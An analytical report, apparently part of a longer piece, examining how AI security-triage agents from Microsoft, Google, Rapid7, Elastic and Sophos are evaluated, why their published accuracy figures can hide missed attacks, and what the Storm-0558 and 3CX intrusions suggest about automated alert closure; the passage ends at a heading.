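The Security Alert Triage Agent began as a tool for phishing reports. According to *Announcing Public Preview*, a post on Microsoft's blog (cristinadagamah, 2025), more than 90% of reported emails in most organisations are false alarms, which the agent resolves automatically. In March 2026, Microsoft announced in *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026) that it was extending the agent to cloud and identity alerts.

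Microsoft describes how it works in documentation from May 2026:

1. Defender creates an alert of a supported type, which starts the agent automatically.
2. The agent assigns the alert to itself and tags the incident, so that analysts can find everything it has handled.
3. A language model examines the evidence and classifies the alert as a true or false positive.
4. If the alert is a false positive, the agent resolves it. If it is a true positive, the incident stays open for an analyst.
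5. In either case, the agent records an explanation in plain language, the evidence it used and a diagram of its steps.

The documentation describes no separate outcome for uncertain cases, so an alert that a cautious analyst would pass to a colleague must either stay open as a confirmed threat or be closed.

The agent covers 57 kinds of cloud alert, most of them about activity inside containers or on the machines that run them. Some flag activity that is often harmless, such as building a container image on a cluster machine. Others sound serious, such as those for possible log tampering, a credential-stealing tool, or a potential reverse shell, in which a compromised machine connects out to an intruder and accepts commands. Microsoft's list doesn't give the alerts' severities, and nothing in the documentation limits the agent to low-severity alerts, whereas the built-in tuning rules for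 email and endpoints are limited to them. cristinadagamah describes the identity and cloud alerts as "both high risk and high noise".

The email part of the agent is generally available, but the cloud and identity parts were still in preview in the May documentation. They probably still are, because Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), the announcement for the company's November conference, lists several features that had left preview and does not include them. Customers choose which types of alert to turn the agent on for, so unlike the tuning rules, it closes cloud alerts only if someone has chosen to let it.

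### Two limits that work against each other

The agent does not examine alerts that a tuning rule has already resolved. One of the 12 built-in rules resolves phishing reports, the only email alerts the agent handles, so the agent would have no email to triage while that rule is on. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about who must turn the rule off. According to the setup requirements, the customer must do it, but according to the FAQ, setup does it automatically. Either way, customers must find and disable any conflicting rules they wrote themselves.

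The other limit is that analysts can teach the agent only about email. When an analyst corrects a verdict on an email, they can explain why in ordinary language, and the agent turns the explanation into a lesson. The analyst can preview the lesson before saving it, and the software checks it against earlier ones. The agent then uses the lesson as supporting evidence when it classifies similar emails. These lessons give the agent some of the organisational knowledge it needs to recognise a benign trigger.

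An analyst can correct the agent's classification of a cloud alert but cannot teach the agent. Suppose a company builds container images on a cluster machine every night, and the agent keeps classifying the resulting alert as a true positive. The team cannot tell the agent that the build is routine. They could add a tuning rule that resolves the alert, but the agent would then no longer examine it, even when an intruder built the image.

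Microsoft's performance page for the agent would not reveal such a loss. It tracks daily activity, the average time to triage an alert and the computing capacity used, but not the false-negative rate, which customers have to measure separately.

### The 6.5-times figure

In the March announcement, cristinadagamah wrote that the phishing agent "identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone". The number comes from Bono's randomised trial at Microsoft, where it measures the increase in malicious emails found per minute of analysts' time. No agent could have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails in total, because analysts working alone found 79% of them.

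Bono randomly divided 167 outside security analysts into three groups and had each analyst sort 25 emails. The 52 in the control group saw the emails in random order with no mention of AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had marked malicious at the top. The remaining 59 had the same order but did not know that an agent had produced it. Analysts earned more for being fast and accurate, and a malicious email was worth four times as many points as a harmless one.

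The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 sampled emails, so Bono created some by reversing verdicts. To make each error believable, Bono attached an explanation the agent had written for a similar email. Each queue contained five malicious and 20 harmless emails, with one verdict reversed in each group. The agent's apparent precision and recall were therefore both 80%, where recall is the share of malicious emails it catches. According to Bono, this is close to what Microsoft measures internally on large random samples.

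So the phishing agent's false-negative rate is about 20%, which is more useful than the 6.5 figure for deciding whether to let it close reports unread. The agent caught all 11 malicious emails in the sample, but this is weak evidence of a lower rate, because an agent that misses one in five would still catch all 11 about one time in 12. Bono told the 56 analysts who saw the agent's verdicts that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. That figure is its closure reliability, which makes the same performance look much better.

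To calculate productivity, Bono assumed that analysts with the agent would read only the emails it had marked malicious:

Malicious emails found per minute = (share of marked emails that are malicious × share of those that the analyst confirms) / average minutes per marked email

The agent's recall does not appear in this formula. An agent that wrongly closed half of all malicious emails would score as well as one that closed none, if the emails it passed on were of the same quality. Bono attributes 83% of the improvement to analysts skipping the emails that the agent had marked harmless, and 17% to help from its verdicts and explanations.

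The table compares analysts working alone with two versions of the agent, when about 12% of emails are malicious as in the original sample.

| | Analysts alone | With a perfect agent | With an 80% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails found per minute, relative to analysts alone | 1 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Precision | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Recall | 79% | 88% | 70% |

If 20% of the emails are malicious, the 80% agent still raises productivity by a factor of 3.1 and greatly improves precision.

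The results for recall are less reassuring. With the 80% agent, the analysts found 70% of malicious emails rather than 79%. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates the difference at four percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size, and concludes that the agent raised productivity without reducing protection. But the trial was also too small to rule out a real loss. Bono also asked whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as three points either way, and the estimate falls just outside it.

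Still, the control group read every email, which few real teams do. The cautious baseline from the surveys is that teams leave 28% of reports unread. A team with the control group's skill that did the same would find only about 57% of the malicious ones, so even the 80% agent would be an improvement.

### When the agent wrongly marks an email harmless

The analysts who saw the agent's verdicts also sorted the emails it had marked harmless, so Bono could test whether they caught its mistakes. They missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had marked "not malicious", while the control group, who saw no verdicts, missed 17% of the same emails. Recording an explanation with each closed alert is therefore a doubtful safeguard, because a plausible explanation can make a reviewer more likely to accept an error.

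Bono takes this result as support for closing such emails without review, because analysts tend to agree with the agent anyway. But Bono's own figures suggest that review would catch more malicious emails. With the 80% agent, analysts who read only the marked emails find 70% of the malicious ones. If they also read the rest and catch 54% of what the agent missed, the total rises to about 81%. They would have to read all 25 emails in the queue instead of five, which a team with no time to spare might reasonably refuse to do.

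The control group's result also suggests an option that takes less work, which is to have someone check a sample of closed alerts without seeing the agent's verdict. This might work less well in practice than in the trial, because the errors in Bono's trial were artificial, on emails that the real agent had classified correctly. An email that deceives the agent may also be harder for people to classify.

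The trial covered only phishing, so it is weak evidence for letting the agent close cloud alerts. Much of the evidence about an email is in the email itself, and according to Microsoft's documentation, the original phishing agent can open links and attachments in a safe environment and analyse screenshots of them. But whether a command inside a container is malicious may depend on what the container is for and who normally runs it. According to cristinadagamah, cloud alerts may be fewer than identity alerts but take more expertise to investigate, so the agent would save less reading and make harder decisions. Neither the March announcement nor the May documentation includes an accuracy figure for cloud alerts.

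### Guided Response and the GUIDE dataset

Microsoft had already collected data that could support a broader test. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) describes Copilot Guided Response, an earlier system in Defender XDR that recommends how analysts should investigate, classify and respond to incidents. It was producing millions of recommendations a week, and users gave positive feedback on 89% of their interactions with it.

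Positive feedback from analysts is a poor substitute for measuring recall. An analyst who accepts a recommendation to dismiss a real attack may well rate that recommendation highly, because they don't yet know it was wrong.

GUIDE, the dataset Microsoft released with the paper, is more useful for this purpose. It contains 13 million pieces of evidence from one million real incidents, each with a triage label from the customer's analysts. Researchers can run a triage model on these incidents and count how many it would have closed that analysts had labelled as real threats. The count would still depend on the analysts being right. If an analyst wrongly dismissed an attack, GUIDE records it as harmless, and a model that repeats the mistake is scored as correct.

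## Google: a triage agent judged by its agreement with analysts

Google Security Operations collects logs and alerts from an organisation's systems, including those in Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Google sells it with an AI agent that investigates each alert and labels it a true or false positive. Google judges the agent by how often its verdicts match those of human experts, but has not published the results. This agreement rate is a poor measure of missed attacks because nearly all alerts are harmless.

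### How the agent reaches a verdict

Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes how the Triage and Investigation Agent works:

1. By default, the agent waits five minutes after an alert appears, so that related records have time to arrive.
2. It reads the alert's details. If it rates the alert as low risk, it ends the investigation there.
3. Otherwise it gathers context. It checks internet addresses, domains and files against Google's threat intelligence, looks up when the organisation's systems first and last saw them, and works out which program started which.
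4. It reviews what it has found and plans further searches to fill any gaps.
5. It returns a verdict, a confidence level and a written explanation.

An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most. Analysts can see each step and rerun the investigation to check whether the verdict changes.

The early exit in step 2 saves computing time, but the alerts that look most harmless get the least investigation as a result. An intruder who uses a stolen password may set off an alert that looks routine, and the searches that could expose the theft come only in the later steps. Google does not report how many investigations end early.

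The agent can also investigate only around ten alerts an hour for each customer, according to Google Cloud's *Respond to alerts and cases*, for example five started automatically and five by analysts. Five automatic investigations an hour is 120 a day. If alerts arrived evenly, that would cover the median organisation in Prophet's 2026 survey, which receives about 100 a day, but less than 3% of the 4,330 that Crogl's average respondent receives. Alerts over the limit aren't queued, so a person has to triage them.

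### What counts as a false positive

*Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation* (WendyWillner, 2025), a Google staff post announcing the public preview, defines the two verdicts. A true positive is an alert with enough evidence to justify further review by a person, and a false positive is one without "substantial evidence to support additional review".

By this definition, an alert can be a false positive because the agent found an innocent explanation or because it found very little evidence. If the relevant log was turned off, a real attack may leave too little evidence to count as a true positive.

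Some agents have a separate answer for such cases. *The Metric Nobody Publishes* (Suresh, 2026) describes one that the security company Foresite runs on Google's platform. In July 2026, it gave "unknown" as its first verdict in 439 of 3,724 cases, or about 12%, and passed each of these to an analyst. Foresite sells this agent, so Suresh has an interest in presenting a high rate of "unknown" as a strength. Still, the argument is sound, because an analyst can investigate an alert marked "unknown" but may never see one that the agent wrongly dismissed.

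Foresite also separates false positives from benign positives, which are much the same as the benign triggers that Yang and colleagues found. Suresh warns that if a team files benign positives as false positives, someone may "fix" a detection rule that was working properly.

### Who closes the alert

Google's agent supplies a verdict, and the customer decides what follows from it. The customer can make that decision in advance with a playbook, a stored sequence of automated steps. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* suggests these branches:

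| Agent's verdict | What the playbook does next |
|---|---|
| True positive | Starts a response, such as isolating the machine or blocking the user |
| False positive, high confidence | Closes the alert |
| False positive, low or medium confidence | Assigns the alert to an analyst |

A customer who follows this example will have some alerts closed automatically, even though the agent itself does not close them. Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* promises to keep "the human in the loop for final decision-making", but in the second branch no person sees the alert before it closes.

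The third branch partly makes up for the lack of an "unknown" verdict. How well it does so depends on whether the agent's confidence is low when its verdict is wrong. WendyWillner explains that the confidence score reflects the available corroborating evidence. But Google has not published how often high-confidence false-positive verdicts are wrong, which is the number a customer most needs when deciding whether to use the second branch.

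Playbooks must also handle alerts that the agent cannot process. The customer can set the playbook either to stop or to skip the agent's step and continue. If it continues, later steps must not treat a missing verdict as a finding that the alert is harmless.

Even when no playbook is involved, the agent's verdict can keep people from seeing an alert. In an April 2026 announcement from Google Cloud, Diego Martinez Blanco, head of security technology at the bank BBVA, says the agent "filters out false positives" so that staff can prioritise what needs their attention. If staff never get to the alerts marked as false positives, those alerts are in effect withheld.

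### Five million alerts and no error rate

Google made the agent generally available in June 2026. Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026), in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, report that it had investigated more than 5 million alerts and cut a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds. Support for using its verdicts in playbooks was still in preview. SiliconANGLE's *Google rolls out new Security Operations agents* (2026) had already reported the 5 million figure in April, as the total for the past year.

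The time saved may be smaller than these numbers suggest. According to Google Cloud's own guide, the manual work takes 15–20 minutes, which would make the saving per alert only half to two-thirds as large. As WendyWillner points out, many of the alerts might also have gone untriaged without the agent. For those, it saved no analyst time but provided an investigation that would not have happened, which is arguably the better reason to use it.

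Neither figure shows how often the agent was right. TechInformed, a trade publication, noted in June that Google had given no false-positive rates, no range of results across customers and no detailed criteria for when containment needs human approval. Google also didn't report the agent's false-negative rate or closure reliability, which matter more for deciding whether to let the agent close alerts unread.

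Google does measure quality in some form. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud on the road to autonomous SecOps*, quotes Jon Ramsey, who runs Google Cloud's security business, as saying that a quarter of the time spent building this agent went to writing code and the rest to improving its quality. Google is also willing to publish accuracy figures for other products. In the April announcement, it reported 98% accuracy in internal tests of a dark-web monitoring tool, according to SiliconANGLE.

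Google does not appear to have released an error rate for the triage agent since. In late November, Zorz (2026) interviewed Chris Betz, Google Cloud's chief information security officer, for *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security*. Betz wants a person to be able to understand any automated defensive decision in 60 seconds and reverse it in 30. That would be little help with a wrongly closed alert, because nobody will reverse it unless they have a reason to look at it.

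Customers cannot use the agent's dashboard to find out how often it misses attacks either, because the dashboard would count a missed attack among that day's false positives. Google Cloud's *Monitor alerts on the Triage Agent dashboard* lists charts of the number of investigations, the number of verdicts of each kind, user feedback and computing use.

### What verdict alignment measures

The measure that Google does describe is verdict alignment. A human expert investigates the same alert as the agent, and Google compares the two verdicts:

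Verdict alignment = alerts on which the agent and the expert agree / alerts that both have judged

According to WendyWillner, the experts are Google customers and staff from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Google also tests the agent on "golden datasets", collections of examples with trusted answers, and uses other software to grade the agent's work.

Verdict alignment is useful for finding mistakes. If the agent and a Mandiant investigator often disagree, something is wrong, and developers can examine the individual disagreements to find the problem. A high score is much harder to interpret. In the earlier example, 20 of the 10,000 alerts were related to attacks. The table compares the triage from that example with a program that closes every alert, on the assumption that the analyst is always right.

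| | Agreement with a perfect analyst | Attack-related alerts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Triage from the earlier example | 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) | 2 of 20 |
| Program that closes everything | 9,980 of 10,000 (99.8%) | 20 of 20 |

The useless program scores almost ten percentage points higher than the triage in the first row, which loses points mainly because it passes 998 harmless alerts to a person. Verdict alignment counts each of those alerts as heavily as a missed attack.

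Real analysts also make mistakes, which distort the score further. If an analyst recognises only 17 of the 20 attack-related alerts, an agent that misses the same three is marked correct on them, while an agent that catches all 20 is marked wrong on those three. Google could correct for this by having a second expert settle each disagreement, but that would not uncover the attacks that both the analyst and the agent missed.

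It also matters whether the expert sees the agent's verdict first. In Bono's trial at Microsoft, analysts who saw an agent's verdicts overlooked far more of its mistakes than analysts who didn't see the verdicts. Google does not say whether its experts see the verdict first. Customers have already seen it when they click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside it.

A random sample may contain hardly any attacks. If Google drew 1,000 of the 10,000 alerts at random, it would find two related to attacks on average, and about one time in eight it would find none. A golden dataset could avoid this by including several hundred known attacks, but Google has not described what its datasets contain.

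Google could make the results much more informative without collecting new data. It could report what share of the alerts that experts judged to be attacks the agent called false positives. This would be a false-negative rate that treats the experts' judgement as correct. The security company Sophos has published a false-negative rate for its own triage.

### Rapid7's 99.93%

Other companies do publish a single high percentage. Rapid7's 2025 post, *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy*, describes software that Rapid7 developed in its managed security service and was about to offer to customers who run their own SOC. For those customers, the software suggests whether an alert is benign or malicious and explains why.

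The title calls the 99.93% "benign alert accuracy", but the text calls it a "benign alert closure rate". Rapid7 defines neither term. The figure could mean at least three things, with very different results for the 10,000 alerts in the example:

| What 99.93% might be a share of | What happens to the 10,000 alerts | Attack-related alerts missed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed alerts, counting those that were benign | If it closes 9,000, about 8,994 are benign | About 6 |
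| Benign alerts, counting those it closes | It closes 9,973 of the 9,980 benign alerts | Anywhere from 0 to 20 |
| All alerts, counting those it closes as benign | It closes 9,993 and passes on 7 | At least 13 |

Even on the first reading, closure reliability, the software would miss almost a third of the attack-related alerts if there were 20 of them. Rapid7 does not report how many of its alerts relate to attacks, so readers cannot calculate the share missed from the 99.93%.

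Rapid7 reports processing more than 8 trillion alerts a week, or about 13 million a second. At that rate, it is probably counting something closer to ordinary logged events. If so, the vast majority would be harmless by any standard, and even a crude program could reach 99.93%.

### Elastic's rise from 60% to 92%

The software company Elastic explains its figure much more clearly. *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* (Musquez, 2026) describes how the company's own security team raised the share of correct AI verdicts from 60% to 92%. Elastic counts a verdict as correct if it matches the analyst's stated reason for closing the case, so this share measures the same thing as verdict alignment.

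Elastic got there without changing the AI model. It gave its agents more information about each alert:

- instructions from the people who wrote the detection rule
- personnel records, such as whether the user had recently joined or was about to leave
- analysts' decisions over the past 30 days on alerts from the same rule

Analysts had stopped reading the AI's summaries when 40% were wrong, but they now use them to close most cases quickly.

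But the rise does not show that the agents miss fewer attacks. Musquez does not separate false alarms from missed attacks or report how many attacks there were. Suppose the first version had judged the 10,000 alerts in the example, caught all 20 attack-related ones and raised 4,000 false alarms. It would have been 60% correct. If the second version had raised 780 false alarms but missed all 20 attack-related alerts, it would have been 92% correct. Nothing suggests that this happened at Elastic, but it would be consistent with the published figures.

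Past decisions could push the agents in that direction. Musquez gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that dismissed every alert from that rule would be 96% correct, better than Elastic's overall score, but would miss both real threats. Elastic also instructs one of its agents to treat analysts' past decisions as the truth. If an analyst wrongly dismisses an attack, the agents may use that decision as a reason to dismiss the next one.

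Elastic still has a person close each case, a safeguard that is missing when a playbook closes cases. However, the analyst can now close a case by clicking a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which also fills in the closure notes. Elastic added the button after improving the agents, so it is not clear how many of the matches behind the 92% came from it. Since then, clicking the button has recorded the same agreement whether or not the analyst checked the case carefully.

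## Two intrusions in 2023 in which an ambiguous alert mattered

In June 2023, analysts at the US State Department investigated an alert that could have been mistaken for routine activity and uncovered an espionage campaign against 22 organisations. Three months earlier, the software company 3CX had dismissed warnings about its own phone app, which turned out to contain malware. No AI model withheld an alert in either case, but enough is known about both to ask whether automated triage would have closed the alerts or passed them on.

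### The State Department's "Big Yellow Taxi" rule

In the first intrusion, attackers broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts. The Board links the attackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to the Chinese government.

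Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign access tokens, which a mail server accepts as proof that a user has logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer email, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it also open the mailboxes of governments and companies. The intruders used forged tokens to get into the accounts of the US Commerce Secretary and the ambassador to China, among others. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

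State's SOC noticed anomalies in its mail systems on 15 June. The next day, a custom rule known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi" raised several alerts. The rule relied on a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records when someone opens items in a mailbox and which application they use. The SOC had drawn on three years of dealing with unusual mailbox access, using this log to list the applications that accessed State's mail and to raise alerts on anything out of the ordinary.

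This time an unexpected application appeared in the log. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, explains that it "did not normally access mailbox items" in that environment.

The rule had raised false alarms before, though it is unclear how many. According to the Board, the new alerts "showed activity that could have been considered normal". In a profile published by the Service to America Medals, an awards programme for government employees, Chris DeRusha, a former federal chief information security officer, recalls "a relatively common anomaly".

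Analysts rated the alert as only a moderate-level event, yet they contacted Microsoft the same day, a Friday before a holiday weekend. The Board does not explain their reasoning in detail. The unfamiliar application was one reason to keep investigating, and the choice of mailboxes soon became another. The people affected were supporting the Secretary of State's upcoming trip to Beijing, which would be an odd coincidence if a harmless software change had triggered the alert. By 19 June, State had established that the intruders had accessed six accounts, and it eventually found 13.

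### The victims without the log

State could read MailItemsAccessed because it had bought Microsoft's G5 licence, which included enhanced logging. According to the Board, few if any of the other victims had done so. The Commerce Department learned of its intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June, 17 days after the earliest access later found in records. Microsoft then turned on enhanced logging, but it captured only new activity, so Commerce could not fully assess what had already happened.

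British victims also lacked the log, which made it harder for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. CISA and the FBI knew of no other log that would have exposed the intrusion.

Better triage could not have helped an organisation that had no alert. Even with the licence, an organisation needed someone to write a rule, and the Board heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in detail. Microsoft raised no alert of its own, although the Board concluded that a check for forged tokens would probably have stopped or detected the attack.

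State's report prompted the investigation in which Microsoft identified the 21 other organisations. If triage had closed State's alerts, its false-negative count would have risen by only a few, but the whole campaign might have continued. Gentry Smith, then head of State's Diplomatic Security Service, told the Service to America Medals that the campaign could have gone undetected "for a much longer period of time".

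### Would software have closed State's alert?

Several facts would have made a triage system more likely to close the alert. The mail server had accepted the intruders' tokens, so the access looked authorised. Storm-0558 sometimes connected from places near its targets, probably to blend in, so a location check might have found nothing unusual. The rule's earlier false alarms also made another one seem likely.

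Further investigation could easily have made the alert look even more harmless. This kind of access usually comes from a stolen password or a compromised device, and Microsoft's investigators initially assumed one of these. On Microsoft's early advice, the British centre spent two days gathering victims' devices, but this did not explain the access. A triage agent that found no sign of either cause might have concluded that nothing was wrong. With so little evidence behind it, the alert might have met Google's definition of a false positive.

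The strongest reasons to escalate came from knowledge of the organisation. Software would have needed a list of the applications that normally read State's mail, and ideally the mailbox owners' jobs and travel plans. Elastic's agents are given some information of this kind, but they are also given analysts' past decisions, which in this case would have included labelling alerts as false alarms.

Microsoft might have had another advantage, because its investigators recognised infrastructure associated with Storm-0558 once they looked. A triage program with the same threat intelligence might have recognised it too. A program given only the alert and its history would probably have closed the alert, but one with a good baseline and a low threshold for escalation might have done as well as the analysts.

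A filter limited to low-severity alerts, such as Microsoft's built-in email rules, would not have withheld this one if it had carried the moderate rating that State gave it. But people assigned that rating after looking at the alert. If software had rated it low, the filter could have withheld it.

### The 3CX desktop app, from first detection to confirmation

3CX makes internet phone software for customers including large companies such as Toyota. In early 2023, intruders added malicious code to its desktop app, which 3CX sent to customers as an ordinary update. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the victim receives malware from a supplier it trusts. The alerts were about staff computers rather than cloud servers, but they posed much the same problem for triage.

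- **November 2022.** The intruders may already have had access to 3CX's systems, according to an analysis by the security company Volexity that ReversingLabs describes. Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* reports how they got in: a 3CX employee had downloaded infected software from another supplier, Trading Technologies.
- **22 March 2023.** SentinelOne, whose security software watches how programs behave, began to see a spike in detections of the 3CX app. Its software blocked the installers and quarantined them by default.
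- **The following week.** Customers asked about the warnings on 3CX's forum. The day before the attack became public, one of them suggested that 3CX contact SentinelOne to find out whether the detection was a false positive. A 3CX representative replied that there were too many antivirus companies to call them all, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*.
- **29 March.** CrowdStrike, Sophos and SentinelOne published warnings about the app. ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack* gives the company's own account, which is that it received a report of the problem that evening.
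- **30 March.** 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, publicly acknowledged the attack and advised customers to uninstall the app.
- **31 March.** Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre issued an alert, the NCSC's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* (2023).

The company had a warning before its stated date of 29 March. In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, Galea said he had seen an antivirus alert about the app the week before.

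### Why the alerts looked false, and who dismissed them

Galea told CyberScoop that security products flagged the app "quite frequently" because of the way internet phone software works, so 3CX did not take the new warning very seriously. Staff checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus programs. None of the programs reported a virus, and Galea said "we just left it at that".

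The result was much less reassuring than it seemed, because SentinelOne had detected the app by what it did when it ran, which a file scan does not test. An antivirus program may also miss malware that nobody has catalogued yet.

The app also carried a legitimate signature, which shows that a file came from its stated publisher and has not changed since the publisher signed it. The signature offered no protection because the malicious code was already in the app when 3CX signed it. Apple had notarised the Mac installer, meaning it had checked the file for malware and found none.

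Waiting for more evidence might not have helped at first. Huntress, a security company, found that part of the malware stayed inactive for seven days before contacting the attackers' servers. MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, gives a delay of one to four weeks. With either delay, an analyst who installed the update and watched it for an afternoon could have missed the later stages.

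3CX was not alone in dismissing the alerts. According to ReversingLabs, many organisations and managed security providers judged them to be false positives and whitelisted the app, so that their security software would allow it. Such an exception works much like a suppression rule, but was especially dangerous here because it could let the malware run as well as hide the warning. People were wrong to override such warnings, since SentinelOne's automatic quarantine had been correct.

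Help Net Security's *3CX customers targeted via trojanized desktop app* (2023) quotes a social media post saying that products from four security companies had flagged the app before the public warnings, and that 3CX had told customers the alerts were wrong. A customer could reasonably have given some weight to 3CX's word, since it knew the app best, but 3CX did not know that intruders had changed the app.

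### Would software have closed the 3CX alerts?

Automated triage could well have made the same mistake, because it often relies on the same checks. A trusted publisher, a valid signature and a clean scan are reasonable evidence that a program is harmless, but a supply-chain attack can pass all three checks because the attacker inserts new malware into the program before its publisher signs it.

An invented example shows how far this could mislead a program. Suppose that harmless software passes each check 95% of the time and ordinary malware passes each 20% of the time. If the program treats the checks as independent, three passes reduce the odds of malware by a factor of:

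(0.95 / 0.20)³ ≈ 107

If the odds were one in ten before the checks, they would now be about one in 1,000, and the program might close the alert with high confidence. But if a supply-chain attack passes all three checks 95% of the time, the passes are mainly evidence against ordinary malware and barely change the odds of a supply-chain attack.

There were also good reasons to escalate. Detections rose suddenly on 22 March, and several security products flagged the same app. The app's behaviour was itself suspicious because it ran shellcode, a small piece of machine code that attackers often load directly into memory. Elastic advised customers not to make exceptions for alerts about shellcode or process injection (running code inside another program).

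A triage system with access to only one customer's alerts might have missed the wider pattern. A provider with many customers could have seen the same update trigger the same alert across its customers within days, which would have been a strong reason to investigate. But if many customers had already whitelisted the app, a system that learned from their decisions might have counted their shared mistake as evidence that the alert was false.

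3CX now has a forum for such warnings, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where it promises that staff will raise each one with the company whose product produced it, as the customer had asked in March 2023. Similarly, an automated system could keep a behavioural alert open when the only reason to close it is the program's good reputation.

### Why wrongly closed alerts rarely become public

Neither case indicates how often automated triage closes alerts from real cloud attacks. Public incident reports are a poor source for that number, because a wrongly closed alert usually comes to light only if something else exposes the attack and someone then checks the old alerts. Commerce found out about its intrusion only because Microsoft told it, and Microsoft had found out from State.

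By then the evidence may be gone. Microsoft dated the start of the Exchange intrusion to 15 May, but the Board heard it could have begun earlier, because Microsoft based the date on logs it normally kept for only 30 days. The intruders at 3CX may have had access for more than four months before the first known detections, longer than GuardDuty keeps suppressed findings.

An organisation that finds the closed alert has little incentive to publish it, because doing so could embarrass the organisation, expose it to lawsuits or show attackers what its software ignores. Even a public mistake can take months to correct. In September 2023, Microsoft wrote that the stolen signing key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a file saved when a system fails. It soon realised it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions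 from the Board. Most intrusions never receive such a government review.

The 3CX dismissals became known partly because they happened on a public forum and Galea spoke about them candidly. If a triage model had closed the same alerts in customers' private systems, outsiders would probably not have heard about it. More than three years later, *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) uses 3CX to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts, although people made the error in that incident.

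A lack of well-known failures is therefore weak evidence that automated triage is safe. Even if it had closed alerts from dozens of real attacks over the past year, the public might have heard of very few. To get a credible error rate, someone has to deliberately check closed alerts, including those nobody has complained about.

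## Sophos: a false-negative rate from six months of live use

Sophos has published a false-negative rate measured on live alerts, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google have not done for their cloud triage. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes software that closes alerts in Sophos's own SOC. Over six months, it cut the alerts shown to analysts by 61%, with a false-negative rate of 1.36% over millions of alerts.

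Sophos sells managed detection and response (MDR), a service in which its analysts handle other companies' alerts. The analysts see far more alerts than one company's own team would, but they know less about each company's business.

### How AACT predicts an analyst's decision

AACT estimates the probability that an analyst would add an alert to an investigation and notify the customer, based mainly on what analysts did with similar alerts. Each alert has a category (the kind of suspicious activity) and one or more entities, such as users, machines or processes.

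1. AACT looks up how often analysts investigated earlier alerts in the same category over the past day, week and 30 days. It does this for the customer concerned and for all customers together.
2. It does the same for each entity in the alert and keeps the highest rate. Sophos's experts advised that one recently suspicious account or machine is reason enough to look.
3. It repeats both steps for the share of alerts that analysts labelled malicious.
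4. It adds how long ago the customer and the entities last had an alert of this kind, and a few facts from the alert itself, such as how late in an attack this activity usually comes.
5. A gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, turns all this into a score between 0 and 1.
6. If the score is below a chosen threshold, AACT closes the alert before it reaches an analyst.

The rate in the first step is a simple fraction:

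Investigation rate = alerts in the category that analysts investigated / alerts in the category that analysts resolved

If analysts resolved 200 alerts about unusual logins at one company last month and investigated four of them, the investigation rate is 2%. The next such alert would probably get a low score, unless it named an account that analysts had investigated the day before.

Turcotte and colleagues do not give the threshold. Whoever runs the system sets it according to the false-negative rate they will accept, and a higher threshold closes more alerts, including more that analysts would investigate. It must be well below 0.5, because in tests on past alerts a threshold of 0.5 would have closed about 22% of those that analysts had investigated. A lower threshold closed 34% of the alerts, with a false-negative rate of 1.5%. The live system had already closed the easier alerts in that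 period, and counting those brings the reduction to 74%.

### What the 1.36% is a share of

AACT sends analysts only a sample of the alerts it would otherwise close. A sampled alert counts as a false negative if it should have gone into an investigation.

This kind of sample directly gives the share of closed alerts that deserved investigation, which is one minus closure reliability. To get a false-negative rate, the researchers would have to scale those errors up to all closed alerts, then divide by all the alerts that deserved investigation. Turcotte and colleagues do not show this calculation for the live figure. They use the standard definition of a false-negative rate in their other tests, so they probably used it here too.

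The two readings would differ substantially. The six-month dataset contains 1,202,868 alerts, of which AACT had closed 728,834 and analysts had investigated 161,886. The table applies both readings to this dataset.

| | 1.36% of alerts that deserved investigation | 1.36% of closed alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts wrongly closed | about 2,200 | about 9,900 |
| False-negative rate | 1.36% | about 5.8% |
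| Closure reliability | 99.7% | 98.6% |

Turcotte and colleagues add that the errors amount to less than one alert per customer per week, but this is consistent with both readings. Even the larger reading gives only about 380 errors a week, and *A Needle in a Haystack* (Labrèche, 2026) describes a SOC that manages thousands of companies' networks.

Even a miss rate of 5.8% is well below the rough human baseline of 35–39%. If analysts read everything that AACT passes on and recognise 85–90% of the attacks, the whole process misses 15–20% of attacks at that rate and 11–16% at the lower estimate.

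### How the sample could bias the rate

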